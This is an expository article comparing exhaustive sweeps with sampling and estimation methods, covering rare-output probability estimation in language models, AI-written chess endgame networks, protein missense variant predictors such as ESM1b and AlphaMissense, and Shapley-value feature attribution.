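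Checking moves one at a time can be just as misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote another pair of networks, one for the queen endgame and one for the rook endgame. The queen network found all 2,448 available one-move checkmates and never left the queen where the king could capture her for free. But its move brought checkmate closer in only 39% of positions, and it won 9% of 3,000 games against an opponent that chose the reply that was worst for the network. In almost all the other games it ran out of moves. The rook network won 0.57% of its games.

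The networks' design allows perfect play. Garrido Merchán reports that Claude Opus 5 also built versions that store the tablebase's answers in their weights, and these force checkmate from every position. But the language models failed to find a compact set of rules that does the same.

All of these counts depend on the reference answers being correct. In another attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both a network and the program to check it, and made the same error in both, treating the king's capture of an undefended rook as illegal. The exhaustive check of single moves missed the error, which was found only by playing complete games. Garrido Merchán's own tables for the rook ending agree with an independent count of the positions and with the sixteen-move maximum to checkmate that Thomas Ströhlein first established in 1970.

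## Rare outputs that random sampling misses

Researchers who can't score every input usually score a random sample, which is a poor way to find extremes. A random 1% of a 256,000-token vocabulary is 2,560 tokens. It includes the highest-scoring token with probability 1%, and at least one of the top ten with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. On average, the best token in the sample ranks about 100th in the full vocabulary. For a 95% chance of including the top token, a researcher would have to score 95% of the vocabulary, which takes almost as much computation as scoring all of it.

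The same problem arises when inputs come from a random source instead of a list. If an event has probability p on each draw, n independent draws produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million event, this probability is 9.5% in 100,000 draws, 63% in a million and 95% in three million. A researcher who makes 100,000 draws will usually not see the event, and so can't tell from the sample whether it is rare or impossible.

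Rare outputs can still matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day.

Estimating an event's probability takes more draws than seeing the event once. With n draws and an event of probability p, the expected number of occurrences is np and the relative error is roughly 1/√(np). For a one-in-100,000 event, a million draws give about ten occurrences and an error of about 32%. For a one-in-a-billion event, an error of 10% takes about 100 billion draws, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

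Random sampling is much better at estimating averages and common behaviour than at finding rare outputs. Scores from one of the reward models that Christian and colleagues swept have a standard deviation of 1.4. The average score of a random sample of 2,560 tokens would be within about 0.05 of the true average 95% of the time. If 5% of the vocabulary scored above some threshold, usually between 4.2% and 5.8% of the sample would too. A sweep would improve these estimates only slightly, so it is mainly useful for finding the few inputs with the highest or lowest scores.

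Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that a small sample of a chatbot's answers can miss harmful ones. They put 313 harmful requests to five chatbots trained to refuse them, and used another model to grade the answers. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%.

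Mistakes by the grader could explain part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer even if the chatbot never gave one. The grader is probably more accurate than that, since only 18% of requests seemed to produce a harmful answer from another chatbot, Olmo 3 7B.

### Estimating probabilities down to one in a billion

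Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability of an output that is too rare to find by random sampling. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. For each input, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token and outputs the token with the highest one. Subtracting the highest of the other logits from a chosen target token's logit gives a single number, which is positive when the model outputs the target. The task is to estimate how often this happens on random inputs.

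The inputs came from eight distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, Spanish text fragments, and tokens from Python code. Each input had 21 to 34 tokens, most of them drawn independently at random. With 1,000 choices at each of 20 positions, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible inputs, far too many to score them all.

To get reference answers, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution, more than 100 billion runs in all. For each combination of model and distribution, they picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method estimated these probabilities using about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs.

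Wu and Hilton chose this budget so that plain sampling would almost never produce a target. This holds for most of the range. A token with probability 10⁻⁷ has a 0.65% chance of appearing in 65,536 runs, but at 10⁻⁵ the chance is 48%. They represented plain sampling by the same constant guess for every target, which may slightly understate how well it does on the most common ones.

### Importance sampling

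Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that produces the target more often, then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one. Each sampled input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) occurrences.

Suppose a model outputs the target only when the input ends in "crack", which happens with a probability of one in a million. If a researcher raises that probability to one in ten, the target will appear about 100 times in 1,000 draws. Each appearance has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001, so the weights add up to about 0.001. Dividing by the 1,000 draws gives about one in a million, which matches the original probability.

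The hard part is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton's simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), begins by drawing 256 inputs from the original distribution. It uses gradients to estimate how much the target's logit would rise if a given token appeared at a given position. Averaging over the batch gives a score sᵢ(x) for token x at position i, and the new distribution is

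qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp( sᵢ(x) / T )

The constant T controls how far q can move from p. The method then draws another 256 inputs from q, updates the scores, and continues for 256 batches. The final estimate is the average of the estimates from all batches.

Because ITGIS adjusts each position separately, it can't favour a combination, such as two matching tokens at the end. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it uses the target's logit for the whole input, M(x):

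q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( M(x) / T )

Drawing from this distribution directly is impractical, so MHIS takes a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step it picks a position and uses the gradient to propose a new token there. It accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q over the long run. It discards the first third of the walk, which may still depend on the starting point, and reweights the rest.

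Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target. If they find none, their estimate is zero.

### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation avoids this search. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the model's internal activity or logits, and estimates how often more extreme values would occur.

Wu and Hilton's simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. If the gap averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2, a gap of zero is six standard deviations below the average. Under a normal distribution, a gap that small has a probability of about one in a billion. In practice, they used a similar formula with constants fitted to the reference answers.

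Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the 512 numbers that the model computes just before the logits. It rescales them to remove correlations, then splits each run's numbers into a part along a single direction that matters for the target and a part containing everything else. QLD then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every run. With 65,536 runs, this makes 65,536², or 4.3 billion, artificial activations, the same as the number of real inputs used to compute each set of reference answers. The estimate is the share of these activations that would produce the target. Sorting the first parts makes it possible to count those activations without checking every pair.

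Suppose the target needs an unusual value in both parts, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The chance of both is one in 100 million, so they will almost certainly not occur together in 65,536 runs. But each will occur separately about 6.5 times, so pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 successes in 4.3 billion combinations, which matches the rate of one in 100 million.

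This calculation is right only if the two parts are independent. Removing correlations doesn't guarantee independence, since uncorrelated quantities can still reach extreme values together. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, it improved at first but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting it.

### Which estimates were closest

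Wu and Hilton measured error with the loss r − ln(r) − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 0 for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero would make the loss infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

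| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models. ITGIS had the lowest loss on the one-layer model, and MHIS had the lowest on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think the best method differed because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. MHIS's loss on the four-layer model was 1.48, 44% below the constant guess's 2.62, but a method that overestimated every probability by a factor of 11 would have the same loss. A loss of 2.62 corresponds to a factor of 36.

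The results varied by distribution. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that pair letters with words ("A for American"), compared with 2.30 for ITGIS. For Spanish text, ITGIS did better, at 1.66 against 2.19. The importance sampling methods used more computation than QLD because they need gradients and a separate set of runs for every target. QLD uses the same runs for all the targets in a distribution.

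Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation extrapolation because it could work even when nobody can find an example of the event. They consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be infeasible to reverse. No search will find an input with a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the output as random still gives an estimate of that hash's probability.

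### Multilevel splitting

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without adjusting the estimates to fit known answers, which are unavailable in practice. They found that both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for rare events. They also corrected an error in QLD's published code, which improved its results.

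Their own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. With score s and rising levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K,

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁)

Here s is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The method starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and sets the first level of s so that 40% of them are above it. It discards the rest and copies the remaining ones until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy by up to 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The next round starts from these activations and sets a higher level, and so on until the level reaches zero. Since each full round multiplies the probability estimate by 0.4, a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds.

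The random steps also have to keep the activations realistic. Parulekar and Liu do this with a formula, fitted to 65,536 real activations, for how common each activation is. The estimate can depend heavily on the formula's assumptions about extreme values. In a test with 12 targets and hexadecimal inputs, the standard version underestimated one target by a factor of at least 1,000. With a bell curve, which makes extreme values much rarer, the method underestimated 11 of the 12 by at least that much. The method may also reach activations that no real input can produce.

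Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting partly written answers instead of activations. At intervals, their method groups the answers by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies some answers and drops others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any grouping, though a poor grouping makes it more variable.

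### How the penalty changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu scored the methods with a loss that stays finite for estimates of zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The table shows average losses under two settings. In the first, an estimate ten times too low gets the same loss as one ten times too high. The second is Wu and Hilton's loss with a small change to handle zeros. The two settings have different scales, so losses can't be compared between them.

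| Penalty | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Equal | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Higher for underestimates | 1 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| Higher for underestimates | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Higher for underestimates | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

With equal penalties, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. With the higher penalty for underestimates, QLD did best on all three because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might accept overestimates, but a low loss under this penalty doesn't mean the estimates are accurate. On one distribution, QLD's loss was 5.3, the same as if it had overestimated every target by a factor of about 550.

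Importance sampling came first in Wu and Hilton's test but last in Parulekar and Liu's, mainly because the two tests treat zeros differently. Wu and Hilton's adjustment turned each zero into a small positive number chosen using the known answers. Parulekar and Liu left the zeros unchanged and penalized them by an amount that depends on a constant in their loss. Their results with the higher penalty also show how much the adjustment had helped, since every unadjusted method had a worse average than a constant guess had in Wu and Hilton's test (about 2.5, on almost the same loss). Choosing that guess also requires the answers, however.

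Splitting is also slow, taking nearly seven minutes per target on the two-layer model, compared with one to two minutes for importance sampling and just over a second for QLD.

### Reference answers that come from a sample

The reference probabilities in both studies are estimates too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about 4.3 times in 2³² runs, which gives a relative error of 48%. At 10⁻⁷ the error is about 5%. Many tokens never appeared. Each of these probably has a probability below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but 2³² runs are too few to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from zero.

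The choice of targets biases the lowest reference probabilities upward. A token qualified only if it appeared at least five times. One with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would qualify only if it happened to appear more than twice as often as expected, which would make its reference probability too high.

Parulekar and Liu checked whether this noise affected their results by removing targets with fewer than 20 or 50 appearances. With equal penalties, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD, particularly on the two-layer model. Splitting still did better on all three models for targets with 50 to 200 appearances, where the reference error is at most about 14%. QLD did better on the two larger models for targets with more than 2,000 appearances. Splitting therefore seems to have a real advantage, but only for rarer events.

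Yang and colleagues found a more precise way to get reference values by combining a sample with a partial sweep. They wanted the probability that a given token appears anywhere in a random answer. They generated ordinary answers and recorded the model's probability for every possible next token at each step. For each token, they added up these probabilities over every step up to and including its first appearance, or over the whole answer if it never appeared. The average of this sum over many answers is an unbiased estimate of the token's probability of appearing. Every answer contributes information about every token in the vocabulary, including those it doesn't contain. For the rarest events they report, with probabilities around 10⁻⁹, the errors in the reference values were about 1%. The method relies on having the model's probability for every possible next token, so it doesn't extend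 to events such as "the answer is harmful".

### Errors that don't show in the results

A sweep always finds the highest-scoring input in its set. Importance sampling, activation extrapolation and splitting can handle sets far too large to sweep, but they estimate a probability, and the estimate can be badly wrong with no sign of a problem.

Suppose two kinds of input can produce an event, and one kind accounts for 99% of the event's probability. If importance sampling finds only the other kind, its estimate will be about 100 times too low. Repeated runs may agree closely because they all miss the same inputs. The method is still correct on average, because it would very occasionally draw an input of the missed kind and give it an enormous weight, but this may never happen in a practical number of runs.

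Yang and colleagues developed an importance sampling method that was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. They monitor the weights during training for problems, but warn that this monitoring "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". They could measure the method's accuracy only because they had chosen events with independent reference answers.

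In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured the probability that a model would give dangerous information in response to each of 100 to 1,000 queries. They used the ten highest values to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their method assumes that −log(−log p), where p is the highest probability among n queries, rises linearly with log n.

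The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual maximum 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They depend heavily on which queries are in the sample, and Jones and colleagues note that a small sample may not reach the extreme part of the distribution. A forecast also doesn't identify which query produces the maximum. A similar method applied to a reward model's vocabulary might predict a top score of about 4.6, but it couldn't identify "LOVE" as the token with that score.

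## Scoring every single amino-acid change in human proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a gene encodes the chain with three DNA letters per amino acid. Changing one letter can replace one amino acid with another, which geneticists call a missense variant. For example, changing CAG to CGG replaces glutamine with arginine. According to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), the average person carries more than 9,000 missense variants. Most do little or no harm, but some cause diseases such as cystic fibrosis and sickle-cell anaemia.

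Researchers have seen more than 4 million missense variants in humans, and experts have classified only about 2% of these as pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign. Models can score the rest, along with variants that nobody has seen yet, because there are few enough possible substitutions to score them all. Each position in a protein has 19 alternatives to its natural amino acid, giving 216 million possible substitutions across about 19,000 human proteins. Changing a single DNA letter can produce only about a third of them, or 71 million.

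### How a protein language model scores a substitution

Brandes, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide prediction of disease variant effects with a deep protein language model*, used ESM1b, a model with 650 million parameters. Its developer, Meta AI, trained it on about 250 million protein sequences from many organisms by hiding some of the amino acids and having the model predict them. Given a protein, ESM1b returns a probability for each of the 20 amino acids at every position. The score of a variant is the log-likelihood ratio

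LLR = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

Suppose the original amino acid at some position is glutamine, and ESM1b assigns probabilities of 0.6 to glutamine, 0.06 to lysine and 0.0003 to tryptophan. Replacing glutamine with lysine scores ln(0.06/0.6) = −2.3, and replacing it with tryptophan scores ln(0.0003/0.6) = −7.6. Lower scores predict more damage. ESM1b's training included no information about disease, but evolution tends to remove damaging changes, so they are rare in natural sequences.

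One run of ESM1b on the natural protein gives the probabilities for every position, and therefore the scores of all its single substitutions. About 12% of human proteins are longer than the model's limit of 1,022 amino acids, so Brandes and colleagues split them into overlapping windows. The method needs so little compute that researchers working on another predictor, *PRESCOTT*, used ESM1b to score every substitution in 3,013 proteins on one workstation.

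With this shortcut, ESM1b never processes the altered protein. The score measures how well the new amino acid would fit into the original sequence. For insertions and deletions, which change the length of the chain, Brandes and colleagues ran the model on each altered protein as well. They added up the log probabilities of all the amino acids in the altered protein and subtracted the same total for the original protein.

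### Accuracy on variants with known effects

Brandes and colleagues scored about 450 million substitutions. Their total is higher than 216 million because many genes produce several forms of a protein, called isoforms, and they included all 42,336 known isoforms.

The researchers tested the scores on about 150,000 variants from clinical and population databases. With a threshold of −7.5, ESM1b correctly classified 81% of the pathogenic variants and 82% of the benign ones. On ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their classifications, ESM1b scored a randomly chosen pathogenic variant as worse than a randomly chosen benign one 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.5% for EVE, a leading earlier model, on the same variants. However, EVE did slightly better when the researchers made the comparison within each gene and averaged the results.

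They also used 28 deep mutational scans, laboratory experiments that measure the effects of thousands of variants of a protein at once. On the variants that 43 predictors had all scored, ESM1b's average Spearman correlation with the measurements was 0.426, narrowly the highest of any predictor. Three others averaged between 0.418 and 0.423.

### Variants that matter in only some forms of a protein

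A variant can damage one isoform and leave another working. Brandes and colleagues looked for variants that ESM1b scored above −7 in one isoform and below −8 in another, with the two scores more than 4 apart. They found about 1.8 million, in 85% of the genes with well-documented alternative isoforms.

A random sample would have been enough to estimate how common these variants are, but the full sweep also shows where they cluster. One isoform of MEN1, a protein that suppresses tumours, lacks only five of the amino acids in the main form, yet ESM1b predicts that a region of 30 amino acids is much more sensitive to mutation in the shorter isoform. That region has 570 possible substitutions. A random 1% of the sweep would include about six of them, probably too few to reveal the region's boundaries.

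Most of these predictions remain untested. Other researchers have linked variants in the MEN1 region to cancer, which suggests that the region matters but doesn't confirm the difference between isoforms. Brandes and colleagues found that a structure predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, fits their explanation, but they warn against using one model to validate another.

### AlphaMissense

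Google DeepMind built AlphaMissense by adapting AlphaFold. It trained the model to separate variants that are common in humans and closely related primates, which it treated as benign, from variants that nobody has observed, which it treated as pathogenic. These labels are crude, since many harmless variants are too rare to have been observed, but they exist for every protein and don't depend on doctors' judgements.

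AlphaMissense gives each variant a score from 0 to 1. Google DeepMind classified 57% of the 71 million variants as likely benign, 32% as likely pathogenic and 11% as uncertain. It set the thresholds at 0.34 and 0.564 to give 90% precision on ClinVar, meaning that nine in ten classified variants were in the correct class. Google DeepMind also compared AlphaMissense and other methods with laboratory scans of 25 proteins, and AlphaMissense did best, with an average correlation near 0.5. Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues (2023) independently tested it against 38 other predictors and also found that it performed better, in *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact than earlier prediction algorithms*.

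Precision depends on what share of the tested variants are pathogenic. According to a training course from EMBL-EBI, a European centre for biological data, AlphaMissense's scores were rescaled using ClinVar so that about 80% of variants with a score of 0.8 should be pathogenic. If half of the variants used for rescaling were pathogenic, a score of 0.8 would be four times as common among pathogenic variants as among benign ones. But clinical geneticists estimate that only about 4.4% of missense variants in the general population are pathogenic. At that rate, and with the same four-to-one ratio, a variant with a score of 0.8 would have about a 16% chance of being pathogenic.

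### Where 43 predictors agree and differ

Several dozen predictors have now scored nearly every human missense variant, so researchers can compare them on the whole set. In *MissenseHMM*, Li and Ernst (2026) compared 43 predictors on 70.8 million variants. They recorded which variants each predictor ranked in its most damaging 10%, then fitted a hidden Markov model using these rankings and the variants' positions along the gene. This statistical model assigns each variant to one of 20 unobserved states, each representing a typical pattern of agreement and disagreement among the predictors.

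Three states contain variants that most predictors rank as damaging. Two others, which cover more than 40% of all variants, contain variants that hardly any predictor ranks highly. The predictors therefore agree on many of the clearest cases but often disagree on those in between. Nine states are specific to one or a few predictors.

Some of these differences are systematic. In one of the three states with broad agreement, four related predictors called VARITY almost never rank that state's variants in their top 10%. They are the only ones of the 43 predictors trained on laboratory scans, which may explain the difference. Another state is about nine times as common as expected at the points where cells start copying a gene.

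The state also affects how strongly a high ESM1b score suggests that a variant is pathogenic. Among variants in ESM1b's top 10%, Li and Ernst compared known pathogenic variants with variants seen only once in gnomAD, a database of genetic variation in the general population. Known pathogenic variants made up 95.4% of this set in the state with the broadest agreement, but only 39.4% in the state associated with the starts of genes. These percentages depend on the mix of variants in the test and don't measure a patient's risk.

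Adding the state to a predictor's score improved its performance at separating pathogenic from population variants by an average of 16%, though the best predictors gained much less. Some predictors had trained on the databases used in this test, so the gains may be smaller on new variants.

Predictors can agree and still be wrong. In the gene AIRE, ESM1b ranks one known pathogenic variant among its least damaging 9% and AlphaMissense ranks it among its least damaging 22%, while a predictor that combines older scores ranks it among its most damaging 10%. Li and Ernst also compared 94 predictors with laboratory data. One of them, PoET, rated different states as most damaging than the experiments did, yet it had the eighth-best accuracy overall.

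### Half a million variants measured in yeast

A missense variant changes one amino acid out of hundreds in a natural protein, and most variants that are compatible with life probably exist in someone alive today. Researchers can also make the altered protein and measure what it does. By contrast, most one-token answers in a reward model's vocabulary are degenerate inputs, and nobody knows what score they should get.

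In *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains*, Beltran, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed every single amino-acid substitution in 1,248 domains, about 1.2 million variants, and put them into yeast cells. A domain is a section of a protein that folds on its own, typically about 100 amino acids long. The researchers attached each domain to a fragment of an enzyme that the yeast needs, so cells with more of the domain grew faster. By sequencing the DNA before and after growth, they identified which variants reduced the amount of protein. After removing poor data, they had measurements for 563,534 variants in 522 domains.

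They compared the measurements with several predictors and calculated a Spearman correlation for each domain. The median was 0.48 for both EVE and ESM1v, a close relative of ESM1b. ThermoMPNN, which is designed to predict protein stability, had the highest median, 0.50. All the stability predictors did poorly on zinc fingers, small domains that need a metal atom to hold their shape. Without these, ThermoMPNN's median rose to 0.57.

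Measurement error accounts for only part of the gap between these figures and 1, since repeated experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with each other. A larger problem is that the experiment measures only how much protein is present, while a variant can also cause disease by stopping a protein from working. Of the 621 known pathogenic variants in the data, 61% detectably destabilized their domain, compared with 40% of benign variants. Many variants that cause Rett syndrome, a severe brain disorder, leave the protein MECP2 stable but probably prevent it from binding to DNA.

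For this reason, general predictors separated pathogenic variants from benign ones better than the laboratory measurements did. Disagreements between the two may therefore be informative. Beltran and colleagues found 102,231 substitutions that ESM1v scored as more damaging than their effect on stability could explain. These were concentrated at sites known to bind other molecules or catalyze reactions. Some are presumably ESM1v errors, but the sites where they cluster are good candidates for further experiments.

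The 522 domains come from about 2% of human proteins. The researchers chose small domains from proteins found inside cells and discarded many that gave too weak a signal. They also tested each domain without the rest of its protein. The results give little evidence of how accurate the predictors are on, for example, proteins in the cell membrane.

### One threshold for every gene

A predictor can rank variants well on average and still be misleading for a particular gene. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* compared AlphaMissense with zebrafish tests of 37 variants in IRF6, a gene involved in facial development. AlphaMissense classified 34 of them as pathogenic, including 15 of the 18 that the tests found to be benign. The errors were in the opposite direction for part of the eye protein myocilin. *GOLF* reports that, out of 32 variants tested, AlphaMissense and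 a fine-tuned ESM1b each labelled 10 pathogenic variants as benign.

Lowering the threshold for myocilin and raising it for IRF6 might correct some of these errors, but changing the threshold wouldn't help with CPA1, another gene on which AlphaMissense does badly. *Making sense of missense* explains that CPA1 variants cause pancreatitis by giving the protein a harmful new effect, and that variants that only stop it working are usually harmless. AlphaMissense often classified these loss-of-function variants as pathogenic because it had predicted damage to the protein.

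Geneticists deal with such errors by treating a score as one piece of evidence among several. Under the points system that clinical laboratories are adopting, a variant needs at least 6 points to count as likely pathogenic. *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) used variants with known effects to work out how many points to give each score.

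| Evidence that a variant is pathogenic | AlphaMissense | ESM1b |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own threshold | 0.564 | −7.5 |
| Supporting (1 point) | 0.792 | −10.7 |
| Moderate (2 points) | 0.906 | −12.2 |
| Strong (4 points) | 0.990 | −24.0 |

Neither of the developers' thresholds qualifies for even one point. Brandes and colleagues' accuracy figures help explain why. If 44 of every 1,000 variants are pathogenic, a threshold of −7.5 flags about 36 of them along with 172 benign ones, so only 17% of flagged variants are pathogenic. Bergquist and colleagues also object to Google DeepMind's use of "likely pathogenic" for 32% of all variants, because the term has a stricter meaning in clinical genetics. They found that AlphaMissense and ESM1b were at best modestly better than the older predictors laboratories already used.

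These thresholds are still the same for every gene. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this on MSH2, a gene in which harmful variants raise the risk of cancer. The predictor was REVEL, an older model whose scores tend to be high for this gene. The general thresholds gave evidence in the correct direction for 53% of the known variants, compared with 93% for thresholds fitted to MSH2.

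Only 132 genes had enough known variants for their own calibration. For another 2,637 genes, Chen and colleagues pooled the known variants from domains with similar score distributions. They matched domains using the predicted scores of all possible missense variants in each one, so this method requires a complete sweep. Pooling increased the share of variants that received any evidence from 68% to 74%.

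Reward-model scores can't be compared between prompts, and variant scores have a similar problem between proteins. *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics* (Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues, 2025) introduces popEVE, a predictor designed to make scores comparable between proteins. It combines evolutionary data with data on variation in human populations. Harvard Medical School, where some of the researchers work, reports that popEVE can distinguish variants that lead to death in childhood from those that lead to death in adulthood.

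Predictors are most useful alongside experiments. In *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*, Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined calibrated scores with laboratory measurements for 40 genes. This let them classify 75% of 16,115 variants whose effects had been uncertain, and fewer than 1% of variants with known effects received a conflicting classification. They also had enough evidence to classify 62% of 90,530 variants that nobody had yet observed, so a doctor who finds one of those in a patient won't have to wait for a new study. However, the 40 genes are only about 1% of those relevant to disease, and few others have enough laboratory data.

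### Changes that these sweeps leave out

A model whose only input is the amino-acid sequence can't detect harm that occurs before the protein is made. Some variants disrupt splicing, in which the cell cuts and joins its working copy of a gene. Others create an early stop signal, which often causes the cell to destroy that copy. Brandes and colleagues found that ESM1b was little better than chance at identifying which early-stop variants were pathogenic.

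Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) covers some of these effects in a much larger sweep. It contains predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome, including the 98% of the genome that doesn't code for proteins, and gives each change a single impact score that incorporates AlphaMissense. Kahn (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion* that, in solved cases of rare disease, this score ranked the responsible variant among a patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an older method. The model is weaker on enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, and Google DeepMind has not validated it for clinical use.

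None of these sweeps covers combinations of changes. A protein of 400 amino acids has 7,600 single substitutions, but about 29 million pairs and 73 billion triples. All human proteins together have more than a trillion pairs. ESM1b's shortcut doesn't work for combinations, because a run on the natural protein shows how well each new amino acid fits the original sequence, not how well two new ones fit each other.

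Adding the scores of two single changes would correctly score the two together only if their effects were independent, and often they aren't. For example, if two neighbouring amino acids hold a protein together because one is large and the other small, enlarging the small one may be damaging unless the large one shrinks too. Biologists call such interactions epistasis.

Beltran and colleagues' data suggest that epistasis has a fairly small effect on stability. Related domains differ at many positions, so the researchers could check whether the same substitution has the same effect in different surroundings. They fitted a model to 26 domain families, assuming that it does. The model's predictions had a median correlation of 0.80 with the measurements and accounted for about 81% of the variation that wasn't due to noise. The model was less accurate for domains that differed more from those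 it was fitted to, and the measurements for 25,410 variants differed from its predictions by more than chance would explain. These variants were concentrated in the domains' tightly packed cores, where each amino acid touches many others.

This evidence comes from natural domains, which evolution has already filtered for combinations that work, so it may not apply to random pairs of new substitutions, which haven't been filtered this way. The experiment also measured only the amount of protein, so it doesn't show whether effects on binding or chemical activity add up in the same way.

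## How sweeps compare with feature attribution

A sweep ranks inputs but doesn't explain why any one of them got its score. The usual tool for that is feature attribution, which divides a model's output for one input among that input's features, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image. Each feature gets a number, and users generally take a large one to mean that the feature mattered.

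Shapley values, the best-known form of attribution, come from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. With n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The result is the average change in the output when feature i is added, over all orders in which the features could be added. SHAP, a popular program, estimates these values.

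Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the researcher fills the gaps from a baseline, such as an input of all zeros or an average over many inputs. Another common method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the input x and adds up the effect of each feature on the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

With both methods, the numbers add up to the difference between the output for x and the output for the baseline.

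### An example with three features

Suppose a model has three features that are each 0 or 1, and its score is f = x₁ + x₂ − 5x₁x₂x₃. To explain why (1,1,0) scores 2, a researcher compares it with the baseline (0,0,0). Since x₃ is 0 in both, changing x₁ or x₂ from 0 to 1 always raises the score by 1. The Shapley values are therefore 1, 1 and 0, and integrated gradients gives the same attributions. A sweep of all eight inputs, sorted by score, shows that x₃ can still have a large effect, because (1,1,0) has the highest score and (1,1,1) has the lowest, −3.

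| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Switching x₃ on takes the input from the highest score to the lowest. The Shapley values are still correct, because they only divide up the two-point difference in score between the input and the baseline. But they are calculated from only the four inputs where x₃ is off, so they contain no information about what happens when it is on. The plain gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, does show that raising x₃ lowers the score, since its value for x₃ at (1,1,0) is −5.

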